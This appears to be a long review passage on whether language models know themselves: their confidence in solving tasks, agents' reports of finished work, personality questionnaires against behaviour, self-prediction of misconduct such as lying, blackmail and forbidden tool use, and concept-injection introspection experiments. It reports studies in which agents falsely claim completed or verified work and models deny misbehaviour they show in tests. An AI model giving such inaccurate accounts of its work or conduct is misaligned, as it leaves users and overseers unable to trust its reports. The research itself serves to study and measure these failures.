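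The most extreme claim of underconfidence comes from an independent researcher's forum post about long multiplication. He gave Claude Opus 4.5 twelve problems, ranging from multiplying two three-digit numbers to multiplying two fourteen-digit numbers, and told it not to run code. It predicted a 92% chance of solving the three-digit problem, 15% for six digits and less than 0.5% for eight digits or more. It solved the first four and then gave up. When he required it to attempt every problem and get the same answer by two methods, it solved all twelve, though it still predicted less than a 1% chance of solving the hardest. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash also did better than they predicted.

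The 27-digit product in the post is correct. However, the experiments are small, with four runs of each version, one of which he discarded as an outlier. He used the companies' public apps and could not rule out that GPT and Gemini had run code without showing it. Nobody seems to have reviewed the results, and the forum automatically rejected the post under its rule against work that relies on a language model.

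Claude's 3% prediction for the seven-digit multiplication was fair under the original conditions, because it stopped trying on the long problems and failed them. The clearer underestimates were its predictions of 40% for the five-digit problem and 15% for the six-digit one, both of which it got right. Its predictions below 1% became badly wrong only when the instructions made it persevere. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it can do a long calculation may therefore get an honest "no" even if it could do the calculation with better instructions.

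Kale's *Mirage of Mastery* found similar instability in GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model generated science, technology, engineering and medical problems that it labelled as within its abilities. Kale then swapped technical terms, changed the numbers by about 15% and translated the instructions into German, French or Spanish, and experts removed any versions that had become harder. The models labelled between 46% (Claude) and 79% (GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3) of these versions as beyond their abilities.

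Kale concludes that the models had been overconfident about the original problems because they had memorised similar ones. But if the altered problems were no harder, the results fit equally well with models that could solve the originals and underestimated themselves when they refused the altered ones. Telling these explanations apart would require the models' success rates on both sets, but the study measured what the models claimed they could do.

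### Reports of finished work

People who hand a whole job to an agent seldom ask it to estimate its chance of success. They read its final message, where it usually reports that the work is complete. In one session examined in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to check every part of a feature. The agent replied that all ten tasks were in place and the whole chain worked. The developer tried the feature and immediately got an error, because the database lacked a column it needed.

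In 2026, several teams measured how common this is, in different ways. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked at failed tasks on AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday jobs in simulated phone apps, where the database shows whether the agent did the job. Agents designed to announce when they had finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. Rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 89%. False claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents said they were done after exploring very little.

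*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents files to review. In 67.9% of runs, the agent never opened at least one assigned file. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. This differs from overconfidence because the agents could have checked which files they had opened in the text available to them, whereas an agent that wrongly says its program works may have misjudged a hard question.

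*AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build or modify other agents. Its figures are lower, partly because it counted a claim as unsupported only if the records contradicted it. In 13 of the 33 runs that delivered a modified agent, the agent made at least one such claim about its own work. Agents that built something new also made six unsupported reports. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the more recent models in these studies, reported that its final program produced the required output in both test cases, although it had never run that version. Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent validated one round after a judge had told it that none of the citations matched.

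Most of these rates cover only failed or incomplete runs, so they don't mean that most reports from agents are false. But *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out that even an agent that finishes the job can misdescribe what it saw, what its files contain or why the solution works.

User complaints give a rough idea of what goes wrong outside the laboratory. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted user-reported failures and found that the agent misstated what it had done in 679 of them (10.3%). In another 204 (3.1%), it misstated its tools or abilities, such as whether it could send an email. Users can only report the misstatements they notice, and a false claim that a task is finished may go unnoticed for months.

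### Training that rewards honest percentages

Part of the cause may be how developers train models to solve problems. A common method gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A wild guess therefore never earns less than giving no answer, and the model loses no reward by stating it with complete confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) proposes having models give a confidence *q* with each answer and basing the reward on both.

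The simplest version subtracts a penalty called the Brier score, which is (*q* − 1)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of being right. If it states 90% (*q* = 0.9), its average penalty is 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81 = 0.57. If it states 30% (*q* = 0.3), its average penalty is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, and no other number gives a lower average. Scoring rules are called "proper" if a model gets its best average score by stating its true chance of being right.

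A model that deliberately gives a wrong answer and states 0% confidence avoids any penalty but scores nothing. A model that gives its best answer, with probability *p* of being right, and states *p* scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average, or 0.09 in the 30% example. So the best policy is to answer as well as possible and report the true chance of being right. Under some other proper rules, the deliberate mistake would score higher. With a logarithmic penalty, for instance, the honest 30% answer would average about −0.31, compared with 0 for the mistake. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that the proof holds only for a certain class of proper rules.

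The Brier score also rewards a model for giving higher probabilities to the tasks it is more likely to solve, so a model can't get the best score by stating low confidence on everything. For the model that solved five of six easier tasks and one of four harder ones, stating 60% for all ten would give a Brier score of 0.24 (lower is better). Stating 83% for the easier tasks and 25% for the harder ones would reduce it to 0.16.

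*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the approach by also training the model to state its confidence in its reasoning steps, as well as in its answer. Both methods need problems with answers that a program can check, and both have the model give a percentage for an answer it has just worked out. Training a model to forecast whether it can finish a long software job is harder, because each training example requires the whole job, and a faulty test at the end would train the model to predict failure on work it had done correctly.

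## Models' descriptions of their character and conduct

A model's claim to be empathetic is harder to check than its prediction that it can fix a bug. The prediction can be checked once the model attempts the fix, but empathy is a trait, which should show across many situations. Psychologists measure traits with questionnaires in which people rate how well each statement describes them. Researchers have given the same questionnaires to language models, and some have compared the scores with how the models behave.

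### ChatGPT's empathy scores

In *Exploring ChatGPT's Empathic Abilities*, Schaaff, Reinig and Schlippe (2023) gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) four empathy questionnaires and one that measures autistic traits. ChatGPT did not pick from the answer options, such as "strongly agree", so three people read each answer and chose the closest option.

Most of ChatGPT's scores were below human averages. On the Empathy Quotient, which runs from 0 to 80, it scored 34, compared with averages of 41.8 for men and 47.2 for women. On another questionnaire, which has separate scales from 0 to 28, it scored 16 for taking other people's perspective, close to the men's average of 16.8, but 11 for empathic concern, where men averaged 19.0 and women 21.7.

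In the same year, medical professionals judged ChatGPT's answers to patients to be more empathic than physicians' answers. The professionals rated replies, while the questionnaires ask about tendencies such as feeling compassion, so the two results don't conflict. OpenAI had probably trained ChatGPT to deny having feelings, as ChatGPT did when Pringle used it. If it responded to a statement about compassion with that denial, the three readers would have had to give it a low score, which would reflect the denial and not how empathic its replies were.

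A person's score on the Empathy Quotient is informative because psychologists have compared such scores with other facts about people. More than 80% of people diagnosed with Asperger syndrome or high-functioning autism, for example, scored below 30. Schaaff and colleagues acknowledge that no validated method existed for measuring empathy in chatbots, so ChatGPT's score of 34 may not mean what the same score means for a man.

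Their significance tests don't help with this, because they compare a single score with the average of a large group. ChatGPT's score of 9 for personal distress counted as significantly lower than the men's average of 9.46, although 9 is an ordinary score for a man.

### Response bias

Questionnaire answers can also depend on things other than the trait being measured, which psychologists call response bias. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reviews evidence that language models tend to agree with statements whatever the content (acquiescence), tend to choose answers that make them look good (social desirability), and give different answers when the order of the options changes.

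A model that tends to agree with statements might rate both "I notice when a user is upset" and "I often miss that a user is upset" 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Questionnaires usually reverse the score for statements like the second, so its 4 becomes a 2 and the average is a neutral 3. With only the first statement, the model would have scored 4 for attentiveness just by agreeing.

Reversed statements do not correct for social desirability bias. A model that always gives the admirable answer would rate the first statement 5 and the second 1, and so would a model that really is attentive, so only their behaviour could distinguish them.

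The later training that turns a model into an assistant seems to make it describe itself more favorably. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to six small models before and after this training. The trained versions described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their trait scores varied less when the researchers repeated the questions. The training may have made the models more agreeable or only taught them to describe themselves that way.

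### Broad traits against behaviour

Han and colleagues tested twelve trained models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen3 235B, on tasks adapted from psychology. In one, the model chose how many of 32 cards to turn over after being told that some carried penalties. In another, it answered a moral dilemma, then saw it again with a user's opposing opinion, to measure how readily it switched to the user's view. Other tasks measured stereotyped associations, whether a model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether that confidence stayed the same when the model reviewed its answer.

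The researchers then checked whether the traits models claimed were associated with the behaviour psychologists would expect. People who describe themselves as agreeable, for example, tend to conform more. Only about 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the direction found in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Qwen3 235B was the one model that matched the human pattern clearly more often than chance.

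Telling models to adopt a personality widened the gap between their self-descriptions and their behavior. Models told to be agreeable gave much more agreeable questionnaire answers, but their tendency to give in to users changed little and inconsistently. An operator who writes "you are warm and caring" into a system prompt may therefore get a model that describes itself as caring but treats users much as before.

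Self-reports may still have some value, for two reasons. First, the human pattern may be the wrong standard, because a model could be agreeable in its own way without conforming to strangers' opinions on moral dilemmas. Second, questionnaires such as the Big Five, which covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, were written to describe how people differ, and models may differ in other ways.

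Contreras, an independent researcher, dealt with the second problem by writing 300 questions about things that chat models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each question 30 times. Their answers fell into five groups, which he calls responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. He then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated a sample of 300 on the same five traits.

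On average, the models' self-ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.09. The human ratings were noisy, so even perfect self-ratings could have correlated with them at only about 0.55 to 0.78, which is still far above 0.09. Three AI judges' ratings of the replies correlated much better with the human ratings, at 0.51.

People agreed more reliably about models' guardedness, meaning how readily they refuse or hedge, than about any other trait, yet the models' self-ratings of guardedness correlated with people's ratings at −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, though with only 25 models the true figure could be zero. Models that described themselves as wordy did not write noticeably longer replies.

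Relying on AI judges alone could have hidden some of this. For responsiveness (adapting to users and engaging with them), models' self-ratings correlated with AI judges' ratings at 0.53 but with people's at only 0.18. The evidence for this difference is a single test that was only just significant. If the difference is real, a company that used another model to check its model's self-description would find that the two agreed, though its users might not.

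The questionnaire's two formats also gave inconsistent results. Contreras had the models rate statements and choose what they would do in short scenarios. Both formats covered the same tendencies, but they ranked the models in unrelated orders. A better set of traits did not help much, because a model's account of them depended on how he asked.

### Specific intentions

Broad traits are weak predictors of particular acts in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed about 0.20. People's stated intentions for a specific situation are better predictors, with a correlation of about 0.47. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined whether the earlier study, by largely the same team, had used the wrong questions.

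A Big Five item might ask a model whether it sees itself as cautious, while one of the new items asked whether it intended to turn over cards carefully when making risky decisions in this card game. The researchers gave both kinds to 11 models, either in the same conversation as the task or in a separate one. They varied settings such as the system prompt and checked whether each model's behaviour changed along with its answers. The correlations therefore describe changes within a model and do not show whether a model that claims to be more careful than others actually is.

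When the questions and tasks were in the same conversation, models' answers to specific questions correlated with their behaviour at 0.40 on average across three of the four tasks, which is within the human range. Big Five answers predicted almost nothing. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, three showed a statistically significant correlation, and two of those were in the opposite direction to the one expected.

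Most of this success disappeared when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. The table shows correlations for specific intentions, except in the first row, which uses the model's attitude to the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that matches accuracy | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to a user's opinion | 0.47 | −0.07 |
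| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations (against the intention to avoid them) | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clear positive link overall. Qwen 235B fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

The questionnaire itself influenced the models, which tended to adopt the behaviour it asked them to evaluate. A model that has just written that it intends to resist pressure from users may resist because it wrote that sentence. In a separate conversation, the models gave similar answers about giving in to users, but their behaviour no longer followed the same pattern. People may also be more likely to keep a resolution they have written down, but unlike a model starting a new conversation, they can remember it the next day.

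When someone asks a chatbot whether it will flatter them, the answer may make that conversation more candid, but it reveals little about how the chatbot will behave in the next one.

In the stereotype results, the stronger a model's stated intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were, in both kinds of conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues expected this reversal and count it as agreement with theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. Still, anyone who relied on the model's stated intention would be consistently misled about its bias.

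The team also gave the models character descriptions, hoping that a stable identity would restore the link between separate conversations. This made the models' self-descriptions more consistent but did not make their behaviour match those self-descriptions.

### The generic-agent control

A model might correctly predict that it will give in to mistaken users more often on philosophy questions than on arithmetic. That prediction may reflect only general information about AI assistants, most of which behave this way. As with predictions of success, it shows self-specific knowledge only if it is more accurate than a well-informed outsider's prediction.

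Blandfort and Pawar built their September 2026 study around this comparison. They used nine evaluations:

- whether an applicant's demographic group changes decisions about loans, jobs or parole
- how often a model answers exam questions correctly
- how often it abandons a correct answer when a user objects
- how often it chooses an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points
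- how often it uses a forbidden tool under pressure
- how often, as an airline's agent, it makes a change that the airline's policy forbids
- how often, as the same agent, it passes the customer to a person
- how often it lies under pressure
- how often, in fictional scenarios, it blackmails someone, leaks secrets or lets someone die

The study had twelve model entries. Six were small or medium-sized models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The other six were Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each tested with reasoning on and off.

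Each evaluation covers several situations, such as exam subjects. For each situation, the researchers measured how often a model behaved in a certain way and asked it to predict that rate. They calculated how well the predictions matched the measured rates across situations, so a model scored well if it predicted higher rates in the situations where it was more likely to misbehave. They also asked each model to predict the rates for "capable AI agents in general", and compared each model's behaviour with the other models' predictions about themselves.

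| What the prediction used | Who made it, and about whom | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | The model, about itself | 0.04 |
| A description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.16 |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | The model, about itself | 0.19 |
| The model's measured behaviour in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4, about the model | 0.28 |
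| The exact test items | The model, about itself | 0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model, about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models, each about itself (averaged) | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | Nobody; a plain average | 0.53 |

With only a description, a model's account of itself was almost useless. Showing it the exact items raised the correlation to 0.24, which by itself might look like modest self-knowledge. But the generic question did just as well. (The gap between 0.24 and 0.28 is small enough to be chance, so this does not show that the generic question is better.)

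The 0.35 for other models' answers benefits from averaging several models' predictions, which cancels some of their individual errors. A fairer check compares a single model's predictions with its own behaviour and with that of each other model. Models' predictions correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and at 0.25 with other models' behaviour. If the models had been reporting on themselves, the correlation with their own behaviour should have been much higher.

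A model asked about AI agents in general might imagine what it would do itself, so its generic answers could contain self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar tried to rule this out by rewriting the descriptions without the word "you", and asking about AI agents still worked as well as asking about the model. In an early round of tests, though, models that predicted a named competitor's exam results from the exact items came closer to their own results than to the competitor's. Working through a question apparently affected the prediction, whoever it was about. This is weak evidence that generic answers contain self-knowledge, because in the final round the models had hardly any advantage in predicting their own exam results.

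Reading a model's record helped that model no more than it helped the others. When every model read all the models' records, the average correlation was 0.24 for a model's own record and 0.25 for the others'.

### How much there was to know

A model cannot show self-specific knowledge of behaviour that it shares with every other model. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated how much of each behaviour was particular to the model. If *r* is the correlation between a model's behaviour and the average of the others, and *c* is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements allows, then

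share specific to the model = 1 − (*r* ÷ *c*)².

With *r* = 0.72 and *c* = 0.90, for example, the share is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36.

The share was about 0.04 for exam questions, because models mostly find the same subjects hard, and about 0.10 for choosing wrong answers that earn more points. On these two evaluations, even a model with perfect self-knowledge could have done only slightly better than a good guess about AI in general, so the models' failure to do better is weak evidence that they lack self-knowledge.

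The share was about 0.97 for breaking airline policy, but that evaluation had only seven situations in the final test. The models also saw only the opening of a long exchange with a customer, so a poor prediction could mean that they had misjudged the customer.

The decisions about loans and jobs are a better test because the share for them was 0.76, there were 33 situations to compare, and the models saw everything that went into each decision. The models' predictions about themselves correlated with their behaviour at 0.26, as did their predictions about AI agents in general.

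Even so, the study does not rule out self-specific knowledge. For these decisions, and for giving in to users, a model's predictions from the exact items added a little to what the average of the other models already predicted. This small improvement could come from self-knowledge or from a sensible reading of the items that the average missed.

The newest models' self-reports were not clearly better. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, self-reports from the three leading models improved on those from the smaller models by only 0.02, though the uncertainty range included an improvement of 0.17. When the leading models predicted their own behavior more accurately, they also predicted the behavior of AI agents in general more accurately.

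None of the nine evaluations measures empathy. Researchers could measure it with the same design by asking a model which users would feel understood by its replies, asking the same about AI assistants in general, and comparing both answers with the users' own ratings.

### Flattering answers

Models usually gave more favourable answers when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. Across the six harmful behaviours, the rates they gave for themselves were 15 percentage points lower on average. The difference was 9 points when they were shown the exact items. For exam questions, where a higher rate is better, they rated themselves higher.

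The next table shows how far each kind of answer was from the measured rate when the models had only a description. A negative number means the models predicted less of the behaviour than was measured.

| Behaviour | About itself (percentage points) | About AI agents in general (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a mistaken user | −8 | +5 |
| Choosing wrong answers for points | −2 | +31 |
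| Breaking airline policy | −12 | −5 |
| Using a forbidden tool | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Blackmail, leaks and letting someone die | −33 | −17 |

Flattering self-descriptions are not always less accurate. Models were nearly right about how often they would choose a wrong answer for points, and far too pessimistic about other AI agents. Across all nine evaluations, answers to the generic question were less one-sided in their errors, but their typical error was slightly larger, at 27 points against 25. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the results, so it needs repeating, although they had predicted beforehand that self-reports would be too low.

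One reason for the difference may be that "Would you?" sounds like a request for a promise. In a test of the wording on the six smaller models, 72% of answers were exactly zero when the question asked about the model itself, compared with 49% when it asked about AI agents. Questions about AI agents seem to get an estimate, while questions about the model itself often get a policy, such as "I would not".

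More detail could make the denials stronger. On average, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted that it would choose the answer with more points 75% of the time. That figure fell to zero when the researchers explained that this meant picking a wrong answer for points.

GPT-5.5 never used the forbidden tool in the situations that the final test covered, so its answer of zero was a true denial. But every other model also answered zero, including several that did use the tool, so a user could not have told from the answers alone which models to believe.

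### Training on a model's own record

If ordinary training does not teach a model about its own conduct, developers could try to teach it directly. Blandfort and Pawar tried this with four models. They chose acquiescence, measured as how much more often a model claimed a tendency when doing so meant answering "yes" rather than "no". Acquiescence varies a lot between models, so a model could not learn its own rate just by learning about AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar trained each model on its own measured rates and tested it on categories of question left out of the training.

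All four models became better at predicting their own acquiescence. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.93 for Llama 3.3 70B and from −0.17 to 0.72 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

But the training also changed the behaviour. Llama's acquiescence changed by 27 percentage points on average, so the trained model was partly describing how it had behaved before the training. Gemma 4 31B's changed by only 5 points. In principle, a developer could keep remeasuring and retraining the model until its description matched its behaviour, but each round might change the behaviour again.

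The models also did not learn to describe themselves more generally. After training, Gemma's self-reports about loan and job decisions improved by 0.41, but the average of other models also became 0.12 better at predicting Gemma. Part of the improvement therefore came from Gemma becoming more typical. When the models saw the exact items, training brought no consistent improvement.

The researchers also trained models to predict features of their next reply, such as its second word. The models got better at this, but not at stating how often they would do something across many situations. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the two tasks need different kinds of information. The calculation that produces a reply might also contain the information needed to predict it. But no single calculation shows how often a model gives in to users over a thousand conversations, so a model could reliably state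 that rate only if it had learned it as a fact.

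## Experiments on whether models can observe their own internal states

A model may know little about how it usually behaves but still be able to report what it is processing at the moment. This would be introspection, meaning a report caused by the internal state it describes and not inferred from outside information.

### Correct reports without introspection

A fluent account of one's own mind is easy to imitate. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini Pro 1.5 to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The reply included a claim to have "read the poem aloud several times", which the model had no way of doing. The description was a plausible account of how a person writes a poem, and the training text contains many such accounts.

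Their other example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the software picks each word from the model's likely options. The model is not given the setting. At a low temperature, Gemini Pro 1.0 described its recent replies as consistent and not very creative, and correctly concluded that its temperature was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature had influenced the replies, which had influenced the answer.

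In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), Song, Lederman and colleagues object that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. He can correctly report a fever, and the fever caused the reading, but anyone else in the room could have read the thermometer too. Song and colleagues therefore require *privileged access*, meaning that the model must learn about its state by a process more reliable than any that an outsider without special knowledge could use with the same amount of computation or less. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the everyday example of hunger, which people can recognize in themselves without having to watch how they behave.

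In June 2025, Song and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash write a sentence and then judge whether their own temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered "high" if the prompt had asked for a crazy sentence and "low" if it had asked for a factual one, regardless of the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than other models that saw the same prompt and sentence, and none of them beat chance.

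Temperature is a hard test because the software applies it after the model has calculated how likely each word is. The model can infer the setting only from the words already chosen. Its failure therefore doesn't show whether models can report things they do compute.

### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained a model to predict how it would respond to hypothetical prompts. They also trained a second, stronger model on the same records of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on new prompts. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. When the researchers changed the first model's behaviour with more training, its predictions about itself also changed.

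The second model had the same evidence and more general ability, so the first seemed to be using something that only it had. But a model may predict itself well just because it is more similar to itself than to any other model. In the same way, a woman can often predict what her identical twin will order in a restaurant by asking herself what she would like, even though she has no access to her sister's mind.

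In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) tested whether 21 open models had privileged access to their own knowledge. They asked the models about grammar and about which words were likely to come next, and compared the answers with the probabilities each model assigned to the text. If a model had privileged access, its answers should have predicted its own probabilities better than a nearly identical model could. They found no sign of this.

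Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, accepts that a model can predict its own behaviour better than other models can. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026), he prefers to call this self-modelling, because a model can predict what it would do without examining any of its current internal states.

### Preferences put there by training

Researchers can also train a model to have an unusual preference, then ask the model about it. According to Lindsey's summary, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models to make risky choices and asked them to describe their predisposition when choosing between lotteries. The models described themselves as risk-seeking.

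Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did the same with numerical preferences. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices using randomly generated weights. A model might learn, for instance, to give a flat's daylight three times as much weight as its distance from a station. The models could then report their weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices. Training them to give such reports made the reports more accurate, even for complex decisions that the researchers had not trained them to make.

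Because the weights were random, a model could not have worked them out from general knowledge about AI assistants. This is an advantage over Blandfort and Pawar's questions about typical conduct, which a model could answer from that knowledge. An outsider could estimate the weights by watching the model choose, but would need to see many choices, while the model can answer at once.

It is less clear that the weights caused the report. Training may have separately taught the model to choose in a certain way and to describe itself as choosing that way. The description would then be correct even though the model had not examined anything. It could also become false if the model's preferences changed, much as Llama 3.3 70B's self-description was partly out of date after Blandfort and Pawar's training.

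### Inserting a concept

To find out whether a state causes a report, researchers can change the state and see whether the report changes. Lindsey did this with nine Claude models, all older than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model processes text in a series of layers, and the numbers it computes in each one are called activations. The experiment went roughly as follows:

1. Ask the model to "Tell me about bread" and record the activations in one layer. Subtract the average activations for other words. The remaining numbers roughly represent the concept of bread.
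2. In a new conversation, explain that researchers can inject "thoughts" into the model's network. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about.
3. While the model processes the question and answers it, add the numbers for bread to its activations. In control trials, add nothing.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before it mentions bread, and correctly identifies the concept.

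The model continues with *h* + *αv*, where *h* is the layer's normal activations, *v* is the numbers that represent the concept, and *α* is the strength of the insertion.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. None of the released models claimed to detect anything in 100 control trials. In one failed trial, the inserted concept was "ocean", and Opus denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger insertions could overwhelm the model. After a strong insertion of "vegetables", for example, it said that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

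Researchers ask whether the model detects an injected thought because it could name the thought correctly without registering anything about its own state. If they insert "love" and ask only what the model is thinking about, it may begin "I am thinking about" and end with "love" because the insertion makes that word more likely. Saying that there is an injected thought takes a further step, because the concept of love does not by itself make "yes" more likely. Lindsey also checked whether insertions made Opus more agreeable in general, and found that they did not increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions that it normally answered "no".

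Explaining the experiment to the model made a large difference. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1, without an explanation, whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said yes in 42% of trials with an inserted concept and 20% of trials without one. Only two of the 50 replies with an inserted concept suggested any awareness of it. Users almost never tell a chatbot what to look for, so the result without an explanation is the better guide to everyday conversations.

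Another experiment tested for introspection without asking the model to introspect. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked what word came to mind and then forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. If Lindsey had inserted the concept of bread before the forced answer, the model was more likely to say that it had meant it, and it made up a reason. Inserting the concept after the forced answer had no such effect, so the model was apparently checking the word against an earlier state, much as a person might remember what they had been about to say. A single reply can therefore combine real access to an internal state with an invented explanation.

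Anthropic says it has no evidence that current models can introspect in the same way, or to the same extent, as humans.

### Detecting that something is odd

Lindsey suspected that detection might come from a mechanism that responds to unusual activations. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated his experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both models often reported that a concept had been inserted, but they were much worse at identifying it.

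Qwen named the wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3%. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant things, whatever concept the researchers had inserted. If the models had partly recognised the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "river" for "ocean".

Correct guesses also came later in Qwen's replies, at an average of about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer, while wrong guesses typically appeared about 12 words in. When the researchers stopped the insertion before Qwen began to reply, it detected insertions about as often as before, but for insertions in later layers it named the right concept much less often. The insertion seems to have made Qwen more likely to talk about the concept, which would help it name the concept without recognising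 it. If so, Qwen would be detecting that something had been inserted, but not what it was.

Lederman and Mahowald's checks also give some reason to doubt the detection. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injected thought as to say so of itself. Even at one of the layers where it did distinguish itself from others, it sometimes agreed that it felt as though it had hands (29% of the time) or that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16.3%). At such layers, it reported insertions in itself more often than it agreed with either of these claims, so a tendency to say yes does not explain the whole effect, but the raw detection rate still overestimates introspection.

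Training can improve detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Rivera and Africa achieved detection rates of up to 95.5% with a small amount of extra training, and that their models correctly identified up to 71.2% of concepts left out of that training.

| Model | Detected an insertion | Identified the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
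| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | Scored together with identification | About 20% | 0 in 100 |
| Qwen3-235B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 53.9% at the best layer | 13.9% at the best layer | 0 in 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Lederman and Mahowald) | 31.7% at the best layer | 12.9% at the best layer | 0 in 50 |
| Models trained to detect insertions (Rivera and Africa) | Up to 95.5% | Up to 71.2% | 0% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the researchers used different concepts and scoring. The controls were also small, so even with no false alarms in 30 trials, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 10%.

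Macar and colleagues take the last row as support for their view that models have more introspective ability than they normally show. But the extra training might also have created a new detector. Lederman and Mahowald offer separate evidence for a hidden ability. Even when Qwen and Llama answered "no" after an insertion, their middle layers often made "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" than they did without an insertion. Later layers then suppressed this increase.

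All these experiments put models in a situation they never encounter in normal use. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) trained models to report low-level signals and found that the components that detect inserted anomalies also help report signals that arise naturally in the model. However, the overlap was only moderate, and the paper leaves open whether models have privileged access without such training. It suggests training a different model to predict the first one's answers, which is essentially the comparison Binder and colleagues used.

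### Asking a model to rate its state

Psychologists often ask people to rate their mood on a scale. In *Quantitative Introspection in Language Models*, Martorell (2026) tried this with small open models, mainly Llama 3.2 3B. The model had 40 ten-turn conversations with a simulated user about everyday subjects such as planning meals. After each turn, Martorell asked it to rate itself from 0 to 9 on, for example, how happy it was.

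He compared the ratings with a *probe*, a measurement of the model's activations. To build the happiness probe, he recorded activations while the model generated happy and sad text, then found the direction in which the two sets of activations differed. The probe score is how far the activations lie in that direction. He made similar probes for interest, focus and impulsivity.

The model kept giving the same few numbers, so Martorell averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. If a model assigns a probability of 60% to 7, 30% to 8 and 10% to 5, the average is 0.6 × 7 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 7.1. A slight shift in the probabilities changes this average, but the user may still see 7.

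These averages correlated with the matching probe scores from before the question, with coefficients between 0.40 and 0.76. Pushing the activations in a probe's direction also moved the ratings as expected. On this evidence, researchers could learn something about the model's internal state from its ratings.

*Don't Ask*, Martorell's later revision of the research, reaches a much less favourable conclusion. It covers eight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with between 1 billion and 27 billion parameters, and finds that asking a model about its state changes that state. The models' ratings mostly followed the probe scores taken after the question and were a poor guide to the state before it, which the question was meant to measure.

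The ratings were also not specific to the state being rated. A rating of happiness, for example, might follow the probe for interest more closely than the probe for happiness. In six of seven models, the average rating was less closely linked to its own probe than to the strongest of the other three. This is a strict test, because the strongest of three links will sometimes be high by chance. But a model's ratings of its own state also rose and fell with its ratings of the user's state, almost as much as with its ratings of "the assistant". The self-ratings may therefore partly reflect the mood of the conversation.

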